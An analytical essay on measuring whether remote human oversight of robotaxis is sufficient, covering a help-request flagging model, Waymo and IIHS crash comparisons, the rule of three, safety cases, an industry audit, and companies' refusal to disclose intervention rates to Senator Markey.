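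Unions have an interest in rules that create local jobs or make robotaxis more expensive, but such rules can still protect the public. After the power cut, the safety case for technicians who can reach stranded cars is strong. It is weaker for a ratio of one to three, which would have employed many more people without any evidence that they would catch the errors cars don't report. On the present evidence, the Legislature was right to keep the technicians and drop the ratio.

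## How to judge whether oversight is sufficient

California will publish how long each company's cars block traffic from 2028, but no law limits how often a fleet may mishandle a dangerous scene. Companies, regulators and critics therefore use other tests of whether oversight is good enough.

| Test | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Crash rate compared with human drivers | Whether the cars and their staff together do less harm than ordinary traffic | Errors that hurt nobody, and how much the staff contributed |
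| Help requests per mile | How much work the fleet creates for its staff | Errors for which the car never requested help |
| Response time | How long cars wait for an answer | Whether the answer was right |
| Wrong answers by operators | How reliable the staff are | Scenes that no operator saw |
| Unsafe answers refused by the robot | Whether the software can catch a supervisor's mistake | Mistakes unlike the ones in the test |
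| Safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) | Whether the company has a reason to consider each listed hazard under control | Hazards that nobody listed |

An average response time can hide the delays that matter. If agents answer 990 requests in five seconds each and another ten in ten minutes each, the average is about 11 seconds. A company could truthfully call that "a matter of seconds", although ten cars may have blocked a road for ten minutes. A regulator would learn much more from the slowest 1% of response times.

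A company can measure how often its cars refuse wrong answers by deliberately sending them some in simulation. The score depends on which wrong answers the company chooses. Suppose 90 of 100 would steer the car into an obstacle, and the software refuses them all. The other ten misreport a traffic signal, and it refuses two. The overall score is 92%, but the score for signals is 20%.

Measuring operators' mistakes requires knowing the right answers. Reviewers can check a sample of decisions afterwards. A company could also slip recorded scenes with known answers into the operators' queue, much as airports project images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags.

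### An illustrative model of flagging

In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman asks what happens when a robot fails to request help, can't stay safe while it waits, or gets bad advice. A simple model compares failing to request help with getting bad advice. Its numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real fleet.

Consider only the hazardous scenes that a robot can't handle alone. Let q be the share it flags with a help request, e the share of answers that operators get wrong, and r the chance that the robot refuses a wrong answer. The robot mishandles every scene it doesn't flag, which is 1 − q of the total. It also mishandles a flagged scene if the operator is wrong and the robot obeys. The total share mishandled is

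(1 − q) + q e (1 − r).

With q = 0.9, e = 0.02 and r = 0.5, this is 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109. The robot mishandles 109 out of 1,000 hazardous scenes, and in 100 of those 109 it never requests help.

| Change to the starting values | Share mishandled |
|---|---|
| None | 0.109 |
| Operators make half as many errors (e = 0.01) | 0.1045 |
| Operators make no errors (e = 0) | 0.100 |
| The robot flags 95% of the scenes (q = 0.95) | 0.0595 |
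| The robot flags 99% of the scenes (q = 0.99) | 0.0199 |

Adding operators who only answer requests can therefore prevent at most nine of the 109 failures, even if they make every answer perfect. Better flagging helps much more, and having people watch the video might too. If they caught 20% of the unflagged errors, the share mishandled would fall to 0.089, but they would have to stay alert through hours when nothing happens.

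As the software improves, wrong answers from operators cause a larger share of the remaining failures. They cause about half when the robot flags 99% of the scenes and about nine in ten when it flags 99.9%. A single fleet can have failures from both missed flags and wrong answers. Waymo's filing on the closed freeway lanes mentions no help requests, so flagging may have been the weak point there. In the Austin school-bus case, the car requested help and the operator gave the wrong answer.

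The model leaves out the danger of waiting, which is where extra operators help most. If 2% of flagged scenes went wrong during the wait, for example because the car had stopped in front of an ambulance, that would add about 0.018, twice as much as wrong answers add. The figure could be far higher in a power cut. The model also counts every failure as equally serious and gives the robot the same chance of refusing any wrong answer.

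The hardest number to measure is q, because a company can count the requests its cars send but not the ones they should have sent. It can estimate how many are missing by comparing two separate searches for unflagged errors. Suppose reviewers find 40 in a month of recordings, while police and the public report 20, including 10 that the reviewers also found. The reviewers found half of the errors that police and the public reported, so they probably found about half of all unflagged errors, for a total of about 80. If both groups tend to notice the same conspicuous errors, the true total is higher.

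### Waymo's crash comparison

Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. That works out to about three such crashes instead of about 58. They also had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off.

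Waymo counts its crashes, whoever was at fault, from the reports it must send to NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage estimates from the same counties, limited to passenger vehicles on ordinary streets. It then gives more weight to human data from the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city.

About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. It doesn't adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are in those two categories.

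Waymo also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. A police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, but usually only one of them would belong to Waymo. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with the number of human crashes would make the human rate look far too low.

The method seems careful, and the difference is too large for most of the usual objections to explain. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, still under peer review when Waymo described it, found 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million driverless miles than for human drivers in recent models. So the difference doesn't seem to be just a result of Waymo's cars being newer than average, which should make crashes less harmful. The fall in airbag crashes also can't be explained by the miles Waymo's cars drive with nobody on board to hurt, since the airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

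The comparison is much less informative about oversight. It measures the software and the staff together, so it can't show what would happen with half or twice as many agents. It covers only ordinary streets, not the freeways where Waymo's cars entered closed lanes. It also wouldn't count a car that delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes without hitting anything.

It also leaves out any crash in which nothing touched the Waymo. If a Waymo stops in a lane to wait for help and two other cars collide behind it, the crash counts only if one of them hits the Waymo. The company says it does this because police records treat human drivers the same way. This is consistent, but stopping in the road is the main risk of a system that waits for help, so a test of oversight should count these crashes separately.

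### Independent checks and criticism

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared companies' federal crash reports with police data on human drivers. They removed duplicate reports, then judged which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of the 736 public-road crashes with the automation engaged met that standard.

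IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. Their crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

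The agreement on injuries makes Waymo's claim much more credible. But the IIHS figures are based on 64 driverless crashes and on the researchers' judgement of what people report. They also end before the failures of 2025 and 2026. IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. The institute's president, David Harkey, said the federal data aren't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

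The choice of human drivers for comparison also matters. A report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans found that Waymo's rate of fatal and serious-injury crashes was 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. Professional drivers are a reasonable comparison for a taxi service, since the average for all drivers includes people who are drunk or exhausted. But Changing Lanes, which disputes the finding, points out that one incident makes up a third of the statistical case. Without it, the ratio would fall to 1.0, so the finding depends too heavily on one crash to show whether Waymo is safer or more dangerous than ride-hail drivers.

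Other critics accept the figures but question how widely they apply. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objections that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, and that catastrophic crashes are rare. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, argues that there are better ways to make roads safer even if the cars prove less dangerous. This argument is about how to spend money and attention, so it doesn't help judge whether the cars have enough supervision.

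### The rule of three

If a fleet has driven n miles without a particular type of event, we can be 95% confident that the event's average rate is below about 3/n per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It assumes that events occur at random at an average rate of λ per mile, so the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−λn), which is 5% when λn is about 3.

Waymo recorded no fatal or serious-injury crashes in three of its five areas and lists a 100% reduction for each. The table applies the rule to those three areas, using Waymo's mileage and its rounded crash rates for human drivers.

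| Area | Driverless miles | Crashes expected of human drivers | Upper limit for Waymo, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The result in Los Angeles is convincing. In Austin, the limit is just below the human rate, but the stricter kind of interval that Waymo uses would put it at about 0.175, slightly above that rate. The Atlanta figure shows very little, because average human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of covering the same distance without such a crash.

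Combining the areas gives a much firmer estimate. Three crashes are consistent with a true average of up to about nine over the same distance, which would still be 85% below the 58 expected of human drivers.

Fatal crashes are rarer than less serious ones, so a fleet has to drive more miles to measure their rate. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, calculates that a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it averages 100 million miles between fatal crashes, roughly the human figure. A single fatal crash raises the requirement to about 474 million. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths.

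The rule is easier to satisfy for oversight failures because they don't have to be measured per mile. To show that its agents get fewer than one answer in 1,000 wrong, a company needs about 3,000 checked answers with no mistakes. To show that its cars wrongly pass fewer than one stopped school bus in 10,000, it needs 30,000 encounters in which no car wrongly passes the bus. If Waymo's "thousands" of encounters a week means 3,000, reaching that total would take ten weeks, provided the company noticed every time a car wrongly passed a bus.

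### Why a software update complicates the count

These calculations all assume that the rate stays the same. Each software update may change it, and miles driven before the update are then evidence only about the old software. Waymo traced the failures in which its cars passed school buses to a software release in August 2025. Before the cause was public, Koopman had argued that if the failures were new, they would undermine safety claims based on earlier miles, because those miles had not predicted them.

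Waymo defends combining data from different versions of its technology on the grounds that researchers routinely do the same, even across manufacturers, when they study features such as automatic braking. It adds that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown, and that dividing the data would leave too little in each part. These points hold when the question is whether Waymo's cars have been safer than human drivers so far, but a company installing a new release needs to know whether that particular release is safe.

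Crash data can't show in time whether oversight is sufficient. Suppose a release is in use for six weeks, during which the fleet drives about 24 million miles. At Waymo's past rate, the expected number of fatal or serious-injury crashes would be about 0.27. If the release doubled that rate, the expected number would be about 0.53. The most likely count is zero in both cases, so the company probably wouldn't notice the increase.

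Errors that don't cause crashes are more frequent than crashes, so they give an earlier warning. For each release, a company can count closed-lane incursions, passed buses and wrong answers separately, and divide each count by the number of times the cars met that situation. It can also try a release in a few cars or on old recordings before using it more widely. These checks work best for hazards the company already knows about. The August 2025 release changed how cars predict what other road users will do, and a test of those predictions might not have included a stopped school bus.

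### Safety cases

Waymo decides whether its cars are "safe enough" before each release, using a safety case. It says its crash statistics aren't meant to settle that question.

A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. It divides this into smaller claims about particular hazards, and sets a standard for each and the evidence needed to meet it. For closed freeway lanes, the smaller claims might be that the car recognises 99.9% of closures, that it slows down when unsure, that an agent can answer before the car reaches the cones, and that the car refuses advice to drive through them. Separate evidence for each claim lets a reader see where the argument is weak.

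A safety case is the only one of the tests that can combine all the others, and it can cover a situation that hasn't happened yet, such as an earthquake. Its weakness is that the company writes it. An engineer who wants a release approved may look harder for evidence that it is safe than for evidence that it isn't. Waymo's process evidently didn't stop the August 2025 release or the first attempts to repair it. A good safety case should therefore state what would prove it wrong and what the company will do if that happens. Koopman similarly asks for criteria that decide when a company must take its cars out of service.

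Regulators' approvals are a limited substitute for this kind of scrutiny. In California, the DMV must be satisfied that the cars don't pose an "unreasonable risk", and the utilities commission checks the company's plan for passengers. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026) records how this worked in August 2026. San Diego's transit agency objected to Waymo's expansion because stopped cars might block its buses and trolleys, as cars had blocked streets in the San Francisco power cut. Commission staff asked Waymo how it protects riders and the public during major disruptions. But they ruled the objection outside their authority, since road safety is the DMV's job, and approved the plan. The DMV had approved the expansion in November 2025, a month before the power cut.

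### The AVSC best practice and the TÜV SÜD audit

Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance as part of a review lasting several months, which also covered its safety case programme. The auditors spent several days at one of Waymo's centres and watched training and daily work, according to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey. They found that Waymo followed the best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry programme linked to SAE International.

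The audit has some value because outsiders saw the work and could have found untrained staff, or agents who were actually driving. None of the other six companies mentioned a comparable audit of its remote assistance in its letter.

But the audit tested whether Waymo follows a procedure that the industry wrote. Aurora conforms to this best practice and says it "led the charge" to create the definitions in it. The document covers topics such as training and how assistants should respond to a request. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, Koopman writes that what appears to be the same document "needs a lot of work to address practical safety concerns".

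Waymo's letter gives no error rate or response time from the audit. The announcement came in November 2025, a month before cars waited for answers in the power cut and two months before an agent gave the wrong answer in Austin. Neither event proves that the auditors were wrong, since a programme can follow a good procedure and still make mistakes, but both show that a certificate is weak evidence about results.

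A useful second audit would publish how often agents give wrong answers and how often cars accept them. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a similar case before the one in Austin, in which a Waymo went through a red light in January 2024 after a remote operator's mistake.

### The refusal to disclose intervention rates

All seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often their vehicles get remote help, or what share of those sessions changes the vehicle's plan. His office argues that the public needs these figures to judge how autonomous the cars are and what risks they pose.

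The companies gave several reasons. Waymo called the raw number of requests "not material" to understanding how well its system performs, since the software resolves most of them before an agent answers. It also called the data a trade secret that would show competitors how its engineering is progressing. May Mobility said the rates change quickly and have no standard definition, so comparing them could mislead people. Nuro said disclosing details could create security vulnerabilities.

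Waymo is right that the raw number of requests can mislead. Suppose two fleets each meet 100 hazardous scenes that they can't handle alone. Fleet A flags 95 of them and also sends 900 precautionary requests. Fleet B flags 60 and sends no other requests. Fleet B looks far more independent, with 60 requests against 995, but it misses 40 hazardous scenes while Fleet A misses five. A company required to publish only its total might be tempted to make its cars request help less often.

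This is a reason to publish more detail, however, rather than nothing. The share of sessions that change the car's plan, which Markey also requested, would distinguish precautionary requests from those where the car needed help. Waymo also weakens its argument by telling the senator that improvements have "materially reduced" requests per mile, because if that trend is evidence of progress, the figures behind it are relevant too.

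Needing help isn't in itself a safety problem, as Koopman argues in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, so Markey's office goes too far when it treats frequent requests for help as a sign that the cars aren't safe. The request rate mainly shows how many staff a fleet needs and how badly it would cope without them, which is important information for a city with power cuts.

The objection about definitions is the easiest to answer, because a regulator can write them. Crash reports had the same problem, and IIHS found that even these needed extensive cleaning before anyone could compare them with crashes involving human drivers. The trade-secret argument is somewhat persuasive against monthly figures for each city, but much less so against national figures published a year late or confidential reports to a regulator. Several of the companies offered the senator private briefings, so they evidently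 consider some disclosure safe.

The most valuable figures for safety would be the operators' error rate, the share of wrong answers the cars accept, and the number of unflagged errors found in review. Waymo already measures its agents' correctness. A regulator could require these three figures before considering the total number of requests.

### Does more oversight delay safer transport?

If driverless cars prevent injuries, rules that slow their spread may lead to more injuries. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation model in which deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, complains that people expect these cars to be flawless but accept the number of deaths human drivers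 cause.

In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier presents the opposing argument by comparing self-driving cars to a new cancer drug. People die of cancer during the drug's trial, but the trial is still necessary. He finds both arguments compelling.

Judging by Waymo's own figures, its cars avoid about one fatal or serious-injury crash per five million miles. The fleet drives more than four million miles a week, so stopping all of it for a month would lead to roughly three or four more such crashes if average human drivers covered the same miles. This is a strong reason not to shut down the whole fleet over every fault.

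It is a weak reason to reject narrower measures. If keeping the cars away from school buses removed 5% of their miles, the same calculation gives about one extra crash every six months. That added risk matters, but it seems acceptable for a few weeks while a company proves it has repaired a fault that endangers children. Safety drivers and second opinions needn't remove any miles, but they cost money, which could raise fares and send some riders back to human drivers. Nobody has shown that this effect is large.

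The argument that oversight causes deaths by delaying driverless cars also depends on evidence that the cars are safer, and so far only Waymo has provided it. A company that publishes neither its mileage nor its error rates can't fairly make that argument. Too little oversight can cause delay too. Cruise lost its California permit after one badly handled crash, and Koopman calls its history a cautionary tale for companies under pressure to expand.

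Koopman thinks nobody will know for years whether robotaxis are safer overall at scale. Until then, he expects society to judge the cars incident by incident, and he rejects the idea that a good average excuses specific dangerous behaviour. In a reply to a reader, he calls Waymo's claims overstated and says they wouldn't apply to other companies even if they were true.

He is right about other companies and about deaths, but he seems too sceptical about injuries, since IIHS reached nearly the same figure as Waymo with a different method. Judging by incidents can also mislead, because a strange robot error gets far more attention than an ordinary human one. Still, incidents can reveal faults that the average doesn't show. A fleet can prevent hundreds of injuries and still have a fault around school buses that its owner should repair before the cars go near another bus.

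Koopman suggests a points system for fleets, like the one for human drivers, in which repeated dangerous violations would force a company to take its cars off the road or keep them away from where the violations happen. He notes that a person who illegally passed school buses dozens of times would probably have lost their licence. The comparison should account for distance, because Waymo's fleet drives as far in a week as about 300 people do in a year. Judging a fleet by its points per encounter with a stopped school bus would be fairer than using its total, and would give the company a reason to publish how many stopped buses its cars meet.
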